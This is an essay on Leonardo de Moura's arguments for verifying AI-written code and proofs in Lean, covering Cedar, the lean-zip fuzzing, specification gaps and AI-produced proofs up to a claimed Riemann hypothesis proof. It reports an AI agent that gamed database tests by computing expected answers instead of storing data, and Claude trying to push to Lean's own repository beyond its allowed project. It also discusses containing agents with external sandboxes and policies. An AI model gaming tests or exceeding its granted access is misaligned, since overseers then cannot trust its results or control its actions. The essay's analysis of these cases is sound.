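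Radix is good evidence that agents can work alone for a weekend, but weaker evidence about ordinary software, because the agents did not have to match old code or satisfy a customer. They also avoided a common Lean style for programs with side effects, which de Moura blames on a shortage of examples.

For industrial use he points most often to Cedar, the language in which Amazon's customers write rules about who may do what. AWS engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, about a tenth the size of the real thing, and proved theorems about it. One says that if any "forbid" rule applies, the answer is no, whatever the other rules permit. Customers, however, run a separate program in Rust. So every night AWS feeds about 100 million random inputs to both and compares the answers. At the speeds on the University of Washington slides by de Moura, that takes

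100,000,000 × (5 + 7) microseconds = 1,200 seconds,

or 20 minutes of processor time. No version ships unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date. When de Moura's essay says that AWS "verified" Cedar, this is truer of the model than of the product, and it is testing that connects them. That sits awkwardly with his podcast remark that once people can prove properties "there's no point testing anymore". He said a minute or two later that the two methods complement each other, which is a better description of Cedar.

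Microsoft's proofs about SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, are more closely tied to the product's code. A tool named Aeneas translates the engineers' Rust code into Lean, and the proofs are about the translation. Anyone relying on the proofs must trust Aeneas to translate correctly, but nobody has to maintain a separate model. The work covers parts of the library so far.

Some industrial uses of Lean involve little proof. AWS has a compiler for AI chips written in half a million lines of Lean, and de Moura says its developers mainly wanted a programming language and that the proofs were "like a bonus".

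### What fuzzing found in lean-zip

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. In April Kiran Gopinathan, who later shortened the Collatz disproof, fuzzed lean-zip and published the results on kirancodes.me as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 105 million tests and found two faults.

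The first was in the code that unpacks ZIP archives, a part of lean-zip that nobody had proved anything about. The code accepted the stated size of a file's contents without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of exabytes could crash it.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*. But a 64-bit computer's arithmetic wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. If a malicious file makes *n* equal to 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

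24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and could then write far more into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the bug.

The computer scientist John Regehr (2026), who had fuzzed CompCert some 15 years earlier, recommended the post as an example of someone who takes formally verified code and "finds real problems". People who replied objected that neither fault was in the verified part. They were right, and CompCert's fuzzers had likewise found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations. A fault in the runtime can still expose users to attack, even when the theorem is true.

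The proofs don't fully explain the clean result, either. The fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in code without proofs. The unverified archive code had no memory errors of its own. By comparison, a function in zlib, the C original, could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer, according to the release notes in *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*.

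### From one library to a verified stack

De Moura wants to rebuild the software that other software depends on, layer by layer, with proofs that it is correct. His essay lists cryptography, data structures, the database SQLite, the code that reads web and certificate formats, and compilers. Each piece would be free for anyone to use, and programs built on it would "inherit the proofs".

Some of this work has begun. Signal, the Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation are trying to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust code. In November Verified Garbage (2026) announced an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote in assembly for six processor families. Its Lean proofs show that the code computes the right answers and is "constant time", meaning that an eavesdropper can't learn a secret key by timing it. In February de Moura had used constant time as an example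 of a property that tests miss.

The stack depends on de Moura's claim that if each component comes with a proof against a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction". A commenter in regulator's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Lobsters, replied that combining components is one of the most common ways verified code fails. Two components can each meet their own specification and still break something that matters to the whole system.

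For example, a shop's checkout might guarantee that it will repeat a payment request until it receives a confirmation, while the payment service guarantees that it will charge the card once for every request. Both can be proved correct, but the customer pays twice if one confirmation gets lost.

Another commenter suggested that "shared specification" was meant to cover this, and perhaps it was. If the shared specification includes the rule that each order leads to at most one charge, the proof for the pair will fail and expose the problem. But somebody has to think of that rule, and proving it takes further work beyond verifying the components. De Moura's sentence is defensible if read generously, but it makes this hardest part sound automatic. lean-zip's main theorem is a good model here because it is about two components together.

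### Requirement gaps and model gaps

Two terms used in de Moura's October interview with Lorica describe these failures. They come from the computer scientist Ion Stoica and colleagues, and Lorica (2026) explains them in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*. A requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they write down, and a model gap is the difference between the conditions people assume and those the software runs under.

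Stoica's example is an AI agent that made a simple database six times faster by no longer storing any data. The test values followed a pattern, so the program could calculate the expected answers instead. Formal proof would have helped here, because the cheating program can't satisfy a short theorem stating that, for all values, reading a key returns the last value stored under it.

A proof would miss one problem in the email example. Most people would treat Ann@example.com and ann@example.com as the same address, but `hasDuplicate` treats them as different. The fast program would do the same, so Lean would accept the proof and the website would end up with two accounts for Ann. De Moura argues in his essay that wrong assumptions come to light as proofs that can't be finished. That works when an assumption conflicts with the code or with another requirement, but not when the specification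 is consistent and still wrong.

By Lorica's account, de Moura expects engineers to spend more time writing specifications and checking that they capture what people want. This is sensible, but it describes the work more than it solves the problem of getting specifications right. The Lobsters commenters had already seen people do this work badly with AI help. One described specifications that define "valid" as "P or Q" and then verify that nothing is valid when P and Q are both false, which is true by definition.

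Mathematicians have the problem too. Lorica reports that researchers compared OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with the written argument and found that in one place the Lean version assumed more, so it proved a weaker result. They concluded only that Lean hadn't checked the proof as written, not that the written proof was wrong.

De Moura also told Lorica about Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude apply formal methods to one of the company's software kits and got 16 proposed fixes from a few prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcomed the bugs found but pointed out that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the specification and the model become the bottleneck. They work for a verification company that sells this kind of expertise, but the email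 addresses suggest they have a point.

### Fencing in AI agents

Lorica and de Moura also discussed AI agents, the sandboxes they run in and the security policies that limit them. Nobody can fully specify a good assistant, but a rule about which files it may open is much easier to state, and software can enforce that rule whatever the agent tries to do. In Lorica's words, "A prompt telling an agent to be careful is not a security boundary," so Lorica recommends putting hard limits outside the model.

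De Moura had learned this during the Radix weekend. He had given his agents a GitHub access token that worked only for the Radix project. In his slides, he called this a "good thing" because Claude tried to push changes to Lean's own repository.

Cedar's theorems are about decisions of this kind. If a policy forbids an agent to access a repository, the "forbid" theorem guarantees that no other rule can allow it. The guarantee holds only if every request passes through the policy check, and it can't prevent an agent from doing something foolish with access it legitimately has.

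### Who should own the verifier?

De Moura argues in his essay that the company supplying the AI shouldn't also supply the verification, because that would be a conflict of interest. He says the platform must be open source and "controlled by no single vendor".

He may not be neutral on this. By October he was a vice president at AWS, which sells AI coding tools. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, whose Claude wrote both lean-zip and Radix. According to the Lean FRO's slides, no single company controls the organization. But its philanthropic funding runs only until 2028, and companies that sell AI-written code are an obvious source of more.

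For checking proofs, none of this matters much, because anyone who distrusts Amazon can run a kernel that Amazon had no part in.

Deciding what to prove is different, because a second kernel cannot correct a slanted definition. CSLib, a shared library that aims to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics, has a six-member steering committee. Ullrich's June slides list three members, including de Moura, with Amazon affiliations and two with Google DeepMind. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists Ullrich, the FRO's other founder, among the key people at &Truth, a new company that plans to use Lean to verify AI-generated software. In his essay, de Moura asks who decides what "correct" means and answers that public specifications at least let outsiders see the choice and argue with it. This is true of CSLib, provided that some of those outsiders can read Lean.

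## May to December 2026: what AI leaves for mathematicians to do

Mathematicians also depend on formal statements that somebody has to read. In his 2026 essays and talks, de Moura described this reading as work that AI will leave to mathematicians.

De Moura opened his talk at Stanford's Future of Mathematics Symposium on 1 May with a case he called "vibe proving". Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon had settled a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000. They said, "We used ChatGPT to vibe code a Lean proof." Vibe coding means telling an AI in ordinary language what a program should do and accepting the code without reading it closely. This is much less risky with a proof than with most software, because Lean rejects a wrong proof. De Moura had written of the same case in April that without the verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics.

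Erdős's problems have produced several such stories. Problem 1196 on the list of them had gone unsolved for 60 years when, according to the Simons Foundation, someone aged 23 settled it with the help of ChatGPT and Lean. The computing took just over 80 minutes. De Moura told the foundation that a mathematician using Lean is almost "a program manager who sets the architecture of the project", while people around the world fill in the holes. He meant human volunteers, but an AI can fill in the holes too, and when it does, mathematicians are left mostly with the program manager's job.

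### Why the proof assistant would matter more

In February 2026 de Moura argued in *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI* that the choice of proof assistant matters "more, not less" if AI writes the proofs. It might seem to stop mattering, much as few programmers care what machine code their compiler produces, but he gave two quite different reasons for his view.

The first is that people still have to read definitions, understand statements, guide the strategy and build on the result. De Moura considers the objection that AI could translate any formal statement into English, making the notation irrelevant. He answers that the translation might be wrong exactly where an error would do most harm. Someone who wanted to pass off a weak theorem as a famous one would need only a misleading summary. This is a good argument, and it applies however clever the AI becomes, as long as people want to know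 for themselves what it has proved.

De Moura's second reason is that strong tactics help the AI. He compares tactics to moves in a game. If one strong move replaces hundreds of weak ones, the AI has less to search through and can concentrate on strategy, and the shorter proofs are better material for training the next AI. This reason seems weaker than the first, because an AI that can write a million lines doesn't obviously need short proofs, and nobody has to read a proof for the kernel to accept it. De Moura also has an interest in the conclusion, though he ends the essay by conceding that "no technology lasts forever" and that a superior replacement would count as success.

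How much reading there will be depends on the definitions. According to one of de Moura's Stanford slides, Mathlib is fewer than 1,000 definitions away from covering modern research mathematics. But at the same event, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026), Kevin Buzzard said that "an awful lot of mathematics" was missing and worried about AI formalizing definitions incorrectly. Both can be right, since a single definition may take months of work. If AI supplies the missing definitions, somebody has to check those as well.

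### Tao's test

In his keynote at the symposium, Terence Tao asked for more than a checked proof with a checked statement. He proposed to judge a proof by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". The Stanford Daily reports that he called the work needed to meet that standard "proof digestion", which includes streamlining the proof, explaining it to others and connecting it to past and future research.

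One of de Moura's own examples makes a good test case. His April slides include a puzzle for `grind`, a tactic that he and Kim Morrison developed to handle routine reasoning automatically. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
example (a b c : Rat)
    (h₁ : a + b + c = 3)
    (h₂ : a^2 + b^2 + c^2 = 5)
    (h₃ : a^3 + b^3 + c^3 = 7) :
    a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = 9 := by grind
```

The whole proof is one word. Readers learn from it that the fourth powers add up to 9, but would be stuck if an audience member asked about the fifth powers.

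Here is a proof that would survive the question. Squaring the first equation gives 9 = 5 + 2(ab + bc + ca), so ab + bc + ca = 2. Write p for abc. Then a, b and c are the three solutions of

x³ = 3x² − 2x + p.

Adding this up over the three solutions gives 7 = 3×5 − 2×3 + 3p, so p = −2/3. Now multiply the equation by x and add again:

a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = 3×7 − 2×5 + 3p = 21 − 10 − 2 = 9.

Multiplying by x once more gives the sum of the fifth powers, 3×9 − 2×7 + 5p = 29/3, and the same rule works for every higher power. Lean accepts both proofs.

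De Moura and Tao agree more than this contrast suggests. "The real bottleneck in mathematics is not proof," de Moura wrote in April. "It is comprehension." He says formal mathematics is easier to read than a typeset paper, because a reader can click on any term to see its definition and an AI can explain the steps in words. The Lean FRO has also built Verso Blueprint, which maps how the lemmas in a large proof depend on one another. All of this should help readers digest proofs.

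De Moura and Tao differ over what a person must still do. At Stanford de Moura told the audience that it is their responsibility to check whether the statements and definitions capture a paper's intended meaning, and that "this is still going to be a human activity". A person can do that without following any of the proof. Tao's test also requires someone to follow the argument. De Moura presents the Liquid Tensor Experiment, whose team simplified a proof without fully understanding it, as a triumph. By Tao's standard the team had more to do, although Scholze could presumably have answered questions about the proof.

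De Moura's line about comprehension is also too simple. He lists Shinichi Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory among the structures that exceed human working memory. But mathematicians, including Scholze, who doubts the proof, have argued for years about whether Mochizuki's work contains a valid one, so proof is a bottleneck there as well.

Some mathematicians, such as Hales, care most that mathematics is consistent and reliable in support of "science and civilization". An engineer can safely use a theorem that nobody can explain, but many pure mathematicians would be disappointed with one. On Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*, Steven Strogatz predicted that computers would soon produce correct mathematics that people couldn't understand, like an oracle. Emily Riehl replied that such an oracle would leave mathematicians unsatisfied, because they also want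 a proof to explain something.

### Forecasts from the summer

De Moura made his most detailed predictions in an interview with The Peterman Post, published by about August 2026. By then he had a larger example than the Erdős prize. Erdős had also asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives nearly 2*n* pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, and OpenAI used AI to disprove this, with a proof in ordinary prose.

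Kim Morrison then posted the formalization as a challenge on Lean Eval, the Lean project's leaderboard. De Moura thought experts would need months to do it by hand. By his account, Alexeev, now at OpenAI, produced a million-line Lean proof within about two weeks of the challenge, about a month after the original proof. That is about 70,000 lines a day, so an AI must have written nearly all of it.

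The host asked whether AI could use Lean to create new mathematics or only to verify existing mathematics. In the published transcript de Moura replies, "We see no evidence it can find novel proofs", but he probably said "now evidence". "No" makes little sense just after the unit distance story, and his next sentence begins with "But" and turns to new concepts. On that reading, he thought AI could find new proofs but had not yet shown that it could come up with new mathematical concepts. He counted the unit distance result as a proof without a new theory. He also said that he "would not bet against AI here".

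It is hard to say what would count as a new concept. In April de Moura had described asking Claude to prove, without Mathlib, that there are infinitely many primes. On a slide headed "AI Invented the Auxiliary Definitions", he credited it with the factorial, *n*! = 1 × 2 × … × *n*. The proof takes a prime *p* that divides *n*! + 1. If *p* were no larger than *n*, it would also divide *n*!, and therefore 1, which is impossible. So there is always a prime larger than *n*. Claude chose the definition without being told to, but both the factorial and the argument are in many textbooks. A new concept would have to be absent from the literature and also be useful elsewhere, and other mathematicians need time to find out whether it is useful.

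De Moura predicted that easier formalization would change handwritten mathematics "dramatically" within three to five years, partly because the big AI companies had only recently begun to train seriously on formal proofs. He expected that in ten years some people would still write proofs by hand, as some still make furniture by hand, and polish those proofs to communicate ideas, but he would be surprised to find anyone working entirely without AI. Mathematics with no connection to human purposes would be "some alien thing", he said, so people would remain "in the interface", telling the AI what they want.

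The furniture comparison understates the value of explanation. A factory chair supports a person as well as a handmade one, but a proof that nobody can follow doesn't do the same job as one that people understand. If Tao is right, the polishing that de Moura treats as a surviving craft is much of the profession's purpose.

### Seventeen million lines

In October OpenAI released solutions to 377 problems at once, Chang and Roberts (2026) report in *OpenAI divulga soluções para 377 problemas matemáticos e agita comunidade científica*, a New York Times article in Portuguese translation. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, the release had 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code, which fits de Moura's case for checking. But Xena warns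 that AI-written Lean code needs its own tests, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on many of these papers.

Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes what there was to read: a four-page note, 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Mathlib already had a formal statement of it:

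```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, then the real part of *s* is ½. The second line of conditions excludes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1, where the function is undefined and Mathlib has to assign a value.

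The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. De Moura's own organization, the Lean FRO, endorsed the certificate, which rests on four checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two tools, one of them Comparator, confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was Mathlib's.
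4. The official kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof.

Nobody could have searched 17 million lines by eye for a trick that exploits a kernel bug. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, are verified, assuming set theory is consistent. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that he had only just created con-leche, after the summer's run of kernel bugs convinced him that Lean needed verified checkers. He says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

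This example supports de Moura's division of labour about as well as any could. Humans had only to read a statement of a few lines, and machines did the rest in a day. Experts had settled the statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have changed it to suit the proof.

Tao's test is a separate question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In October, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* (Vaiano, 2026) had introduced de Moura to readers of the Brazilian magazine *Superinteressante* as a Brazilian behind the scenes of a revolution in mathematics. On 26 November, *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* (Vaiano, 2026) reported that a program guaranteed the proof was correct but experts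 couldn't say exactly how the proof worked. At Stanford in May, the Fields medalist Michael Freedman had imagined something similar, verified certificates for problems that mathematicians care about but don't understand, and compared it to "space aliens landing".

### A proof 224 times shorter

A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both versions. The table compares them with Mathlib and two other formal proofs. One of these is a proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, which AI formalized in two weeks.

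| Lean text | Lines |
|---|---|
| Mathlib, May 2026 | 2.2 million |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | over 200,000 |
| Unit distance | 1 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | 17 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, 25 November | 76,000 |

Someone reading one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about eight years without a day off to finish the first version, and about two weeks to finish the second. That pace is far too fast for real understanding, but a determined group could read the second version, whereas no person will ever read the first.

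The first version counts against part of de Moura's February essay, where he wrote that a well-designed system produces proofs short enough that checking speed is rarely the bottleneck. This proof was nearly eight times the size of Mathlib, though checking speed still wasn't much of a bottleneck, since the community finished in a day. The second version supports his older claim that formal proofs are easy to revise safely. Someone who cuts a proof to less than half a percent of its length would normally have to persuade experts that nothing essential was lost, but here Lean could confirm it.

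Length is still a poor measure of readability. `grind` can shorten a proof by hiding steps a reader would want, and the 76,000 lines may not indicate which lemma matters. The reduction does show that most of the original 17 million lines were not essential to the proof, so the original length was weak evidence of how hard the ideas were.

Nobody can tell whether the Riemann proof needed new concepts until people understand it well enough to compare it with what mathematicians knew before. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to work explaining "the new ideas in this proof". That suggests the proof wasn't routine, but a new idea for a proof need not be a new concept of the kind de Moura had in mind. Counting the definitions in the code wouldn't settle the question, because a definition may be anything from a useful abbreviation to the start of a new subject. De Moura's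 summer remark was accurate about the unit distance proof, as he described it, but it may already be out of date.

### Mathematicians at work

The forecast that formalization would spread already looks cautious. By October, Hales could list Fermat's Last Theorem among the formalized theorems. In November, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Introducing the post, Buzzard doubted that he would have believed it in 2024. Alex Kontorovich had told the Simons Foundation that Lean would become ubiquitous in a few generations, but its use for checking papers may become ubiquitous in a few years.

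Taylor uses Lean to improve his own research, which is close to the mixture of human and machine work that de Moura predicted, and he can still give the talk himself. The harder cases are results like OpenAI's 722 papers, which may have no human author who has worked through the argument. Kontorovich points out that journals consider whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean checks only correctness. For example, Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35, which is correct but not interesting.

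Someone has to decide which of the 722 deserve attention and then learn them well enough to teach. Tao spoke at Stanford of an "incentive gap", and there seems to be one here. Mathematicians have long earned their reputations by proving theorems first, and someone who spends a year explaining a machine's proof has not done that. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same symposium that people might soon outsource thinking but could not outsource understanding. Universities and journals would have to start rewarding people for understanding and explaining these proofs.
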